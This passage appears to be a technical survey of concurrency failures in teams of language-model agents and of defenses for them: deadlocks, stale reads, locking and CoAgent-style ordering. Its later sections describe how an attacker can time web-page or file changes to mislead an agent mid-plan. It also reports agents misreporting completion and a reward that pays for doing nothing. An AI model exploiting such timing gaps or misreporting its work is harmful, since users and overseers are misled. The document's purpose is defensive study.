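In one episode with three copies of GPT-5.2, every philosopher saw that both its forks were free and decided to take the right one first, reasoning that a consistent order would help. A consistent order prevents deadlock if it ranks the forks themselves. If the forks are numbered and everyone takes the lower-numbered one first, one philosopher starts on the opposite side from the others. Taking the right fork first can still lead to deadlock because everyone starts on the same side.

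Copies of a model make matching choices in other tasks too. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that agents acting only on a shared observation picked the same target when they needed to divide the targets. In a kitchen game, they all went to the same station, so none of them prepared the ingredients it required.

Reasoning alike helps agents when they need to make the same choice. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested a game in which two agents gain only by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Without communicating, two agents both chose option A and earned 3 and 2 points. If they had randomized according to the game's mixed equilibrium, they would have averaged 1.2 points each.

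Identical agents with identical observations need some source of difference to take on different roles. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes two ways to get one. The agents can act in sequence and respond to earlier choices, or they can order themselves using random strings they generate. The random players in DPBench had such a source of difference, which helps explain why they deadlocked less often than most of the models.

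### What removed the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often. In all these tests, the philosophers acted simultaneously.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Group meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
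| Advice to predict neighbors' moves | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed grabbing order | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

A single round of messages made little difference because philosophers learned of their neighbors' plans one timestep late, after the neighbors had already moved. Messages may have hurt GPT-5.2, whose deadlock rate rose from 25 to 65 percent. Its philosophers did what they had announced only 29 percent of the time.

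With three rounds of discussion, the philosophers exchanged all their messages before anyone moved, so they could respond to each other's plans and settle on different roles. This works because the simulation pauses until the discussion is over. On a real network, message delays would have to be bounded for the agents to know when all messages had arrived. The three rounds also took four to five times as many calls to the model. Letting philosophers remember three or five past timesteps had no detectable effect, because they could not learn from memory what their neighbors were about to do.

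Under the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers were told to take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. In a deadlock, everyone holds exactly one fork, and everyone holds the fork on the same side. If one philosopher holds its left fork, the neighbor who shares that fork can only be holding its own left fork, and so on around the table. The rule makes this impossible, because an even-numbered philosopher with one fork always holds the right one, and an odd-numbered philosopher the left. It therefore prevents deadlock under any schedule and with any delay, as long as taking a fork is atomic and everyone follows the rule.

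It does not ensure that everyone eats. The group ate 22 meals in every episode, and the reported fairness score fits a split of 10, 6, 6, 0 and 0. Two pairs of neighbors reached for the same fork first, and the lower-numbered philosopher won every tie, so two philosophers could have gone without eating throughout.

Advising agents to sometimes wait makes it less likely that they all grab a fork at once. Unlike the fixed order, this advice doesn't guarantee that they avoid deadlock. Even with no deadlocks in 20 episodes, the true deadlock rate could plausibly be as high as 16 percent. The advice to predict neighbors' moves also included a suggestion to wait if everyone was likely to grab at once, so its success may have little to do with prediction.

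Deadlock is less likely in a larger group because more philosophers must make the same choice for it to happen. If each chose a side by flipping a coin, the chance that all chose the same one would be 1 in 4 for three philosophers, 1 in 16 for five and 1 in 512 for ten. GPT-5.2's deadlock rate also fell as the group grew, from 95 percent with three philosophers to 25 percent with five. But three of Gemini's 30 episodes with ten philosophers ended in deadlock, and there would be more chances for it in longer episodes.

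Hasan and BusiReddyGari first presented their results as a weakness of language models, but in a revised version they attribute the deadlocks to the protocol around the model. The effect of the fixed order supports this explanation. The deadlock rates also depend on the prompt. Gemini deadlocked in all 20 episodes when the researchers removed the stated goals, including the instruction to avoid deadlock. The experiment shows that the schedule can have a large effect on copies of a model, but its rates do not predict how often agents would deadlock on another task.

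### High reward without any meals

A group can avoid deadlock by doing nothing, just as two agents that never pay anyone cannot overdraw a budget. This became a problem in a later study of the same puzzle. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, scored each episode with the formula

r = D + 0.5T − 0.3V − 0.1I.

D is 1 if the group avoids deadlock and 0 otherwise. T is the number of meals per turn, V is the variance in meals eaten across philosophers, and I is the share of moves spent waiting.

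The philosophers took turns in a random order for five rounds. The table gives averages over 30 episodes with five philosophers.

| Model | Deadlock | Meals per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.128 |

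Mistral-Small never ate, but it scored almost as high as the best model because it avoided deadlock in 83 percent of episodes. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.0 in every test because the software could not parse any of its outputs as moves.

The formula can penalize eating. With five philosophers and 25 turns, one meal adds 0.02 to the reward but makes the distribution less equal.

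| Philosophers who eat once | Bonus for meals | Penalty for inequality | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.048 | −0.028 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.072 | −0.032 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.072 | −0.012 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.048 | +0.032 |

Ignoring any effect on waiting, a group that avoids deadlock earns more when no philosopher eats than when one, two or three do. For Claude, Grok, Gemini and GPT-5.4, the average penalty for inequality was larger than the average bonus for meals.

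The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B with this reward and found no significant change in its average reward. They did only one training run, which is not enough to show whether the formula teaches models to do nothing.

The study also confirms that newer models can deadlock when they take turns. It does not show whether taking turns helps them, because it did not test the same models acting at once. Its deadlock rates are not directly comparable with those from DPBench, because the prompts differed and eating required a separate move.

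### Coding teams that choose their own tasks

Agents that see the same list of open tasks face a problem similar to that of dining philosophers who see the same free forks. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 20 small programming tasks to teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each task had its own file, and some tasks depended on others. The researchers assigned the tasks in advance in the first experiment and let the agents choose them in the second.

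Both experiments used lock-step rounds, in which all agents received the current task list and replied at the same time. They therefore compare ways of dividing work under the same schedule. In one opening round, three agents claimed the same task because each had seen that it was free. One agent planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Tasks chosen by agents |
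|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Gap between slowest and average agent in a round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

Teams whose agents chose their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. The agents edited the same file in the same round, overwrote files teammates had written earlier, and tried to start tasks before the work those tasks depended on was ready. A lock on each file did not stop agents from overwriting each other's work, presumably because it protected only individual edits, not the whole period from choosing a task to finishing it.

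These teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which agents communicated without completing any work. One Claude agent reported for 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked.

Assigning tasks in advance works like splitting a budget in advance. The drawback is that no agent takes over from a slow one, so the gap between the slowest and average agent was larger in teams with preassigned tasks.

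The comparison may understate the difference because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that did not finish in time and excluded those that kept failing. All 91 repeats were for teams that chose their own tasks. Agents also reported their own tasks as complete, so a finished run did not necessarily produce working code.

### Tests with newer coding agents

Newer versions have since replaced all five models tested in DPBench, and later experiments on scheduling have mostly used programming tasks. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests to change the same program. Contradictory pairs of requests required conflicting changes to the same code, although a single solution could satisfy both. Complementary pairs required the agents to agree on a shared interface, such as whether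 a function returns a list or a dictionary.

When the agents worked at once, both started from the same version of the program, and the researchers merged their changes at the end. When they worked in turn, the second agent started from the first agent's finished version, so each agent's whole job was effectively one atomic step. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final program satisfied both requests. The open-weight figures are averages over three models, each run with two coding tools.

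| Setup | Claude Opus 4.8, contradictory | Claude Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight models, contradictory | Open-weight models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Two agents in turn | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two agents at once | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |

Working in turn helped most when the requests clashed. Claude's improvement on complementary pairs could be due to chance, but all six open-weight combinations improved significantly on both kinds of task. Working in turn used about as many tokens as working at once, although the second agent had to wait for the first.

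When both agents worked at once on contradictory pairs, 58 percent of Claude's failures were cases where each agent's code passed its own tests but no merged version passed all the tests. Messages helped little, partly because agents read them too late. Agents never read about a third of the messages, and read only 21 to 23 percent before making their first edit.

Even when agents took turns on contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote much of the first agent's work in 23 percent of handoffs. The first request succeeded in only 37 percent of those cases, compared with 73 percent of the others. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because they often treated their predecessor's changes as mistakes.

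Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 15 pairs of conflicting tasks, tested three times each, agents succeeded in 3 of 45 attempts when working at once and 27 of 45 when working in turn. On 15 pairs without conflicts, they succeeded in 18 of 45 attempts under both schedules. The 30 pairs came from only seven larger tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even when agents were nominally working at once, the calls to the model ran one after another, so the agents failed because they could not see each other's changes.

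Nikolaev took these pairs from *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark on which two cooperating agents succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both tasks.

Working in parallel can improve quality. On one benchmark in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), agents that wrote separate files in parallel raised the pass rate by 3.2 percent over sequential work, but at 60 percent higher cost. Mediratta and colleagues chose requests that conflict, so their failure rates do not measure how often agents would fail on ordinary work. They also tested only two agents at a time, whereas the last of 100 agents taking turns would have to wait for 99 others.

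## Experiments on controlling concurrent language-model agents

Making agents take turns keeps them from acting on outdated information, but it also makes them wait even when their work doesn't conflict. Databases avoid much of this waiting through concurrency control, rules that let transactions overlap while keeping the outcome serializable. Researchers have recently adapted such rules to language-model agents.

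The main difficulty is again the long gap between an agent's read and its commit. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the seconds or minutes a model spends generating text with the milliseconds a simple tool call takes. In its example, one agent reads a file that defines a function and starts writing code that uses it. Meanwhile, another agent renames the function, so the first agent's code fails when it runs.

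Longer thinking makes such failures much more likely. Suppose other agents change a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. A program that reads the file and acts within 10 milliseconds has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of acting on a stale read. An agent that thinks for two minutes between reading and acting has an 18 percent chance.

### A faulty image left by two correct agents

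In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a stale read on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs services across a group of machines. Each service runs from an image, a packaged copy of its code. A faulty update had given three services the wrong image, and agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of them, geo, using the same image as geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of users' traffic.

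| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three with the faulty image |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image, which is still faulty |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services it found |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found and repaired the canary along with the other three. Either order would have given the canary the correct image, so the actual outcome is not serializable. Nothing raised an alarm, because the canary would not run until the next release.

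Giving the agents separate things to write to would not have helped. Agent A changed only existing services and agent B only created a new one, but each had read something that the other then changed. The two robots sharing a bridge fail the same way when each raises its own flag and reads an outdated copy of the other's flag.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted no differently. However, A's final check listed the canary, and A decided it was outside the task. A more thorough agent might have repaired it, but only because B had created it before that check.

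### Locks and retries

Two-phase locking is the traditional way to prevent such outcomes. An agent acquires a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing to it. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item, but while one agent holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can read or write the item. Agents hold all their locks until they commit, so no other agent can change what an agent has read before it commits. The outcome is then the same as if the agents had run one at a time, in the order in which they acquired their last locks.

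With locking, the two agents on the cluster deadlocked after about 16 seconds. B could not create the canary because A had locked the list of services, and A could not repair geo because B had locked it for reading. The system canceled B's work so that A could continue. B then restarted but had to wait for A to commit before redoing all its work.

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks. The system records what each agent reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether another agent has since committed a change to anything it read. If none has, the finished agent's writes take effect in one atomic step. Otherwise, the system discards the agent's work and the agent starts again.

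On the cluster, B began by reading information about all the services, so each of A's three repairs conflicted with B's reads. A committed first, and B lost about 32 seconds of work. Only the canary's image was wrong, but B could not tell this from the failed check, so it repeated the whole task.

Both methods also assume that the system can hold back or undo writes. An agent repairing a live cluster often needs to see the effect of one command before choosing the next, so its commands can't wait in a buffer. Canceling a deadlocked agent's work requires a way to undo what the agent has already done.

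### A preset order with notifications

CoAgent lets the agents work at the same time but fixes their order when they start. The final result must match a run in which they took turns in that order. Suppose A comes before B. Software between the agents and the cluster then applies four rules:

1. Reads respect the order. B can see A's writes, but A cannot see B's, even if B wrote first.
2. Writes take effect immediately.
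3. If A changes something that B has already read, the software notifies B. B decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work.
4. If both write to the same item and B's write arrives first, the software corrects the order. If necessary, it undoes B's write, applies A's, and then has B's write applied again.

The fourth rule requires each tool to make sure its actions can be undone. For instance, a tool that deletes a database must first save a copy of it.

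In the cluster example, A's list correctly omits the canary because B comes later in the order. A's repair of geo triggers a notification to B. B then rereads the image and corrects the canary with a single command, 6.4 seconds after the repair.

| Method | Time | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No control | 31.8 s | Faulty |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct |
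| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

Notifications would not be enough without a fixed order. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 must set x to half of y, and agent 2 must set y to half of x. Suppose x and y both start at 16, and the agents act at the same time.

| Step | x and y if both agents receive notifications | x and y if only agent 2 does |
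|---|---|---|
| Start | 16, 16 | 16, 16 |
| 1 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 8, 4 |

If both agents receive notifications, each correction makes the other agent's result outdated, so they never stop making corrections. If agent 1 comes first in the order, only agent 2 has to respond to changes. The values then settle at 8 and 4, as they would if agent 1 had finished before agent 2 began.

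### Results on ten pairs of tasks

Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on ten pairs of tasks, five from a simulated office and five from a live cluster. They took one task in each pair from an existing benchmark and wrote the other to conflict with it. A trial passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. They ran each method ten times on each pair, always with the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

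With no concurrency control, only 13 percent of trials passed. Locking and optimistic control raised the pass rate sharply but lost almost all the time saved by running agents in parallel. CoAgent's pass rate was about 5 percent below that of agents working one after the other.

| Method | Speed relative to taking turns | Tokens relative to taking turns | Interruptions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
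| No control | About 1.5 | About 1 | None |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Substantially more than 1 | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | No deadlocks or aborts |

Running two agents at once can at most double the speed, and only if their tasks take equally long, so CoAgent achieved most of the possible speedup. Optimistic control was slower than taking turns because nearly every trial included an abort.

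The researchers chose pairs that would conflict, so the 13 percent pass rate doesn't show how often uncontrolled agents succeed at ordinary work. Locking and optimistic control would also perform better if conflicts were rare. The tests used only two agents at a time. In a larger group, an agent late in the order could receive notifications from every agent before it and have to repair its work repeatedly.

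### What CoAgent's guarantee requires

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the final state matches the preset order. They compare the actual run with an imaginary one in which every read and write happens at its agent's place in the order. The software puts the writes in the right order, and notified agents correct any work based on outdated reads. Every remaining dependency then runs from an earlier agent to a later one, so no cycle like the one in the cluster example can form.

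The proof does not limit how long agents think, but it assumes that each tool call takes effect atomically. This is a much weaker requirement than making an agent's whole task atomic, but real tools may not meet it. For example, a Kubernetes command can set off changes that continue after the command returns, and another agent could read the cluster before those changes finish.

Every action must also go through a tool that declares what it reads and writes. If an administrator changes the cluster directly, CoAgent won't notify anyone of the change. A separate language-model agent can write new tools and their declarations when needed. In a test with 71 cluster tasks, agents with these tools completed 63, while agents with an ordinary command line completed 45. The test didn't measure whether the declarations were accurate enough to prevent conflicts.

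The most unusual assumption is that a notified agent repairs its plan correctly. In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it was relevant. The true rate of such errors is plausibly between 2 and 11 percent. At 5 percent, 14 similar runs would all succeed slightly less than half the time. Lyu and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes, but correct repair will still depend on the model's judgment.

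The guarantee also applies only after all agents have finished and responded to their notifications. Until then, the shared state can break a rule that must hold at every moment. In the cluster example, the canary had the faulty image until B repaired it, which was harmless only because the canary was not yet running. Two agents sharing a budget could briefly overdraw it.

### Actions that cannot be undone

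CoAgent's approach of acting first and repairing later does not work for a payment or an email to a customer. The software therefore blocks such an action until every agent earlier in the order has committed, so the agents are back to taking turns for these actions. If an earlier agent spends an hour editing an unrelated document, the payment is delayed by an hour, and it never goes out if that agent never finishes.

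*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) shortens the wait by tracking each resource separately. The system groups related tool calls into numbered transactions. When a transaction has no more calls to make, the system seals it, so nothing can be added to the list of what it read and changed. The transaction can commit only when every lower-numbered transaction that uses any of the same resources has finished. If something it read has changed by then, it must start again.

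In one example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them later, but holds the email until the transaction commits. Unlike in CoAgent, an unrelated transaction does not delay the email.

Undoing steps after a failure cannot unsend an email. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 attempts to send an email from a transaction that should not commit.

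| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo earlier steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and repeat | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with emails assigned to the wrong category | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have been sent. Two other methods also blocked every invalid email, but they needed more custom code for each tool.

In another experiment, four agents made conflicting changes to the same customer orders. Without any protection, there were 4.97 violations per run. Locking each tool call separately only reduced this to 4.91, because agents released the lock between reading and writing. Locking the whole workflow prevented violations but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average. They waited 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders. Atomix had no violations and no measurable waiting.

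Atomix's guarantee depends on correct descriptions of the tools. When the descriptions left out some of the resources a tool used, 66 violations occurred in 200 trials. The system also needs a coordinating program that detects when earlier work has finished. If an agent hangs, the program may eventually stop waiting for it, but it must then ensure that none of the agent's calls can still take effect. Zhu and Wang faced the same problem when reassigning an unused share of a budget. The prototype runs as a single process, so Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim the same protection across several machines.

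*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) relies mainly on undoing earlier steps after a failure. It divides a long task into smaller transactions, each with a compensating action. If the third of five bookings fails, the system cancels the second and then the first. Other agents may see the first two bookings before the system cancels them.

Chang and Geng state that concurrent workflows should have the same outcome as if they had taken turns in some order, but compensation does not ensure this. In the cluster example, no step failed, so nothing would have triggered a compensating action. SagaLLM also uses separate agents to check plans against recorded constraints, which might catch the faulty image if someone had recorded the rule it breaks.

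In one experiment, Claude 3.7 had to revise a Thanksgiving schedule after a flight delay. Its new plan left a turkey in the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive. SagaLLM addresses such mistakes by storing the constraints outside the main conversation. The experiments did not test agents competing for shared data. The model had all the necessary information and failed to use it, so these results are not evidence about stale reads.

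### Checking versions without checking meaning

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) adapts optimistic control to agents that share text, such as a description of a database. It divides the text into shards, each with a version number that increases with each change. Khan defines a race as a case where two agents read the same version of a shard, both prepare changes, and both commit as if that version were still current, without rereading the shard after the first commit. A program can detect such a race without understanding the text.

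S-Bus records every shard and version that an agent requests from the server. When the agent commits, the server compares those versions with the current ones and rejects the change if any shard has a newer version. The server checks and writes atomically under one lock, so no other commit can come between the two steps. The agent can take any amount of time before committing.

In a stress test of S-Bus and two established databases, agents made 472,750 attempts to commit changes to shared data. The systems rejected 427,308 of them as conflicts, so only about a tenth could have succeeded, and they allowed no corrupted commits. One table in the paper mislabels these rejections as commits. The databases prevented races just as well as S-Bus did, and Khan presents S-Bus as easier to use with agents, not as safer.

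Frequent rejections can prevent an agent from ever committing. With 16 agents writing to one shard, 85.6 percent of attempts failed. If each attempt fails independently, the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − 0.856ᵏ, or about 54 percent at the default limit of five attempts. Reaching 95 percent would take 20 attempts. Khan warns that real conflicts come in bursts, so reaching 95 percent would take even more.

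In another test, four agents planned different parts of a data pipeline. Without the version check, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated shard. With the check, none of 638 did, but this shows only that the check works, since the server rejects exactly the commits that the experiment counts. The result without the check is more informative because it shows how often the agents used outdated information. Khan did not measure how many of those 590 commits made the plans worse.

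S-Bus can also miss information an agent uses. On a set of programming tasks, only 26 percent of the agents' references to shards followed a request to the server in the same step. Many of the other references were to shards the agents had read earlier, which S-Bus still has on record. Counting those, S-Bus covers 99.8 percent of what the agents said they had used. But agents often overstated what they had used, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70 percent.

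Version checks do not ensure that the final text is coherent. When several agents wrote to one shard, a language-model judge found contradictions in every trial with the check and in 85.6 percent of trials without it. The check kept all the agents' contributions, including contradictory ones, while unchecked writes often erased some of them. When each agent had its own shard, the text was coherent in every trial, whether the agents had read current or outdated versions. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only when agents write to separate shards.

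In another experiment, a program fetched the latest version of a shard for an agent but did not make the agent write its text again. The corruption was the same as with no check. A current version number therefore helps only if the agent reconsiders its work when the number changes.

The same issue arises when a separate program decides whether an agent may act. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model suggests an action and a guard checks it against a formal record of the current state. The check and the resulting change to the record must use the same version of the state. The system can ensure this by preventing any other change between the check and the commit, or by checking again if the state has changed. For example, if the guard approves a payment and another payment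 then changes the state, the system must recheck the approved payment before committing it.

For an action outside the system, such as a bank payment, Nasiri and colleagues also require a lasting record of what the system intends to do. After a crash, the system can check that record before paying again. Each action must be safe to repeat, or there must be a way to compensate for it. An action that a person approves must still pass the guard, which can reject an approved payment if the balance has since become too low. These are requirements for anyone who builds the system, and the formal proofs do not cover them.

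### How many coordination failures are caused by timing?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that look like poor coordination are failures of concurrency control. Their examples include stale reads, lost updates, and agents that start carrying out a plan before a correction reaches them. They limit the claim to agents that share changeable data while they think. The mechanism is well established, but much of the evidence they cite does not isolate the effect of timing.

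Their most prominent figures come from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which each agent holds part of the data and all must compute the same answer. Agents submitted too early in 37.2 percent of the analyzed runs and disagreed on the answer in 29.9 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute the first problem to missing synchronization and the second to conflicting concurrent states. They add the two figures and report that 67.1 percent of failures involved concurrency.

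The sum counts 67 runs twice, and the percentages refer to all 301 runs, including 153 successes. Between 61 and 91 percent of failed runs had at least one of these problems, so the mistake may not exaggerate the share. The larger problem is that neither category identifies timing as the cause. All agents in the benchmark act in lock-step rounds, each message is available at the start of the next round, and the original data never change. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, although it could have waited.

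Liu and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the position paper, conclude that the agents' main weakness is in combining information. They also recommend formal synchronization, and a rule that blocks early answers might well help. But the benchmark never varies the schedule, so it cannot show how many failures a different schedule would prevent.

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) tested a system called CAID on reproducing research papers. A manager divides the work between two agents, each with its own copy of the files, and merges their changes after the agents test them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team scored 63.3 percent and a single agent scored 57.2 percent. A single agent has no teammates to interfere with it, so preventing interference cannot explain the team's advantage. The advantage might come from the manager's planning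 or from the extra work the team could do, since the team cost about twice as much to run.

Yang and colleagues also cite a score of 55.5 percent for a team that shared one workspace. This is a better comparison for their argument because both setups have several agents. However, the difference in scores also reflects the use of separate workspaces and merging, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

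Their other evidence has similar limitations. One coding system solved 22 percent of problems with a task graph and 10 percent without it, but the graph helps agents plan as well as act in the right order. Another system took 800 seconds with parallel work and 4,505 without, which measures speed rather than errors. A review of failures classified 36.9 percent as misalignment between agents, a category that is not specific to timing.

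The CoAgent experiments isolate timing more clearly because the same model performed the same pairs of tasks with and without turns. The dining-philosophers and coding experiments that changed only the schedule also isolate timing more clearly. But all these experiments used tasks chosen to make agents compete or conflict, so they cannot show what share of everyday failures timing causes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks cannot separate weak reasoning from poor concurrency control, and call for new ones that systematically vary how much agents compete for the same data.

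## When an attacker chooses the timing

A short gap between reading a file and acting on it rarely causes trouble when other programs change the file at random moments. If an attacker can choose when the file changes, that low failure rate no longer applies, and the risk depends on how well the attacker can predict when the agent will act.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a simple model of this. Suppose a gap of w seconds opens at a moment equally likely to be anywhere between a and b seconds from now. An attacker who makes one change at the best moment hits the gap with probability

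w/(b − a),

or with certainty if w is at least b − a. If a tenth-second gap may open at any time within five seconds, the attacker has a 2 percent chance, and 150 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If the attacker can narrow the five seconds down to a tenth of a second, a single attempt is enough.

### A defense that relied on chance

Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues trace the idea to McPhee, who in 1974 described an interval between a check and the operation that relies on it, during which someone can deliberately change what the program checked.

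The classic case is a privileged program that checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it by name. If, between the two steps, an attacker makes the name refer to a file the user has no right to see, the program opens that file anyway. This can happen even if each step is atomic, because the two together are not.

In 2004, Dean and Hu tried to make such attacks unlikely by repeating the check and the opening. With K extra rounds, an attacker has to hit 2K + 1 gaps in a row. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p²ᴷ⁺¹. The table shows the result for three extra rounds.

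| Chance of hitting one gap | Chance of hitting seven in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 93% |

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues broke this defense, and a stronger version that added random delays, in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. They could slow the program down and tell which step it had reached, so p was close to 1. Like the schedulers that wait for a coin flip, they could react to the program's random choices instead of guessing them. Hu conceded that they had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme.

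Tsafrir and colleagues then designed a new probabilistic defense. It withstood simulated attackers who knew instantly what the program was doing, which seemed to leave a wide safety margin. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke this defense too, and advised programmers to use provably secure methods instead.

### Agents that check first and act later

A language-model agent opens the same kind of gap between two tool calls, because the model has to interpret the first result before making the second call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark to study this gap. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents handle simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. They kept 66 after removing tasks that need only one tool call and tasks about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data.

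The researchers hand-labeled a task as vulnerable if an earlier call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it staying the same. They gave this label to 56 of the 66 reference solutions and to 55 of the plans that GPT-4o produced. The tests included no attacker, so the label means only that a change between the two calls could cause harm.

| Defense | How it works | Result when tested alone |
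|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | A program stops the agent before it completes a pair of calls that GPT-4o has marked as risky | Detected 14% of vulnerable plans |
| Tool fusing | One tool carries out both calls | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

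With all three defenses together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, or from about eight tasks to five. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which make up 83 percent of the 66 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain the difference. The 12 percent may include only runs that the monitor flagged, since 14 percent of 55 plans is about eight, and eight of 66 tasks is 12 percent. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

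Fusing the check and the action into one tool addresses the cause most directly. Both run in a single step of the agent's loop, which removes the more than one second of model reasoning between them. This restores the atomic step from the agent's side, but other processes may still change the data between the check and the action. To prevent that, the service that holds the data must block other writes until the tool finishes, or test the condition as part of the write. Otherwise a short gap remains, which averaged 0.08 seconds in the combined test.

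Many vulnerable pairs also stay unfused. The system fuses only the pairs that the monitor identifies from the tools' descriptions, without considering the user's request or the agent's plan. Other pairs are hard to fuse because the model has to run between the two calls, as when an agent must read an email to decide whom to pay.

In such cases, the system can check again when the write happens. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests this with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. LangChain can show a person the state when the agent requests an action, accept approval later, and carry out the action without rechecking. The protected version refused six writes before running the tool and three more at the moment of the write. In one of those three, the approver had withdrawn consent after the first check.

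### Web pages that change while an agent plans

There is still little research on these gaps in agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found only two on the subject: the benchmark by Lilienthal and Hong and a study of browser agents.

In that study, Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate web pages. The attacker controls a website the agent visits, but not the agent or the browser, and the page must still work normally for people. The researchers used five real websites and nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule.

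| What changes during planning | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that withstood layout changes select a button by its identity in the page's code, so if the button disappears, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else. The other seven click at screen coordinates. Selecting a button by its identity doesn't help when the price next to the button has changed.

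These results show that agents overlook changes, but they don't measure how often agents would go wrong in everyday browsing. In two of the real-website cases, the agent had to report a stock or bitcoin price that updates every few seconds, so any agent that takes longer than that to answer is likely to fail. The expired passwords mainly threaten liveness, since an agent that is always too slow may keep trying forever.

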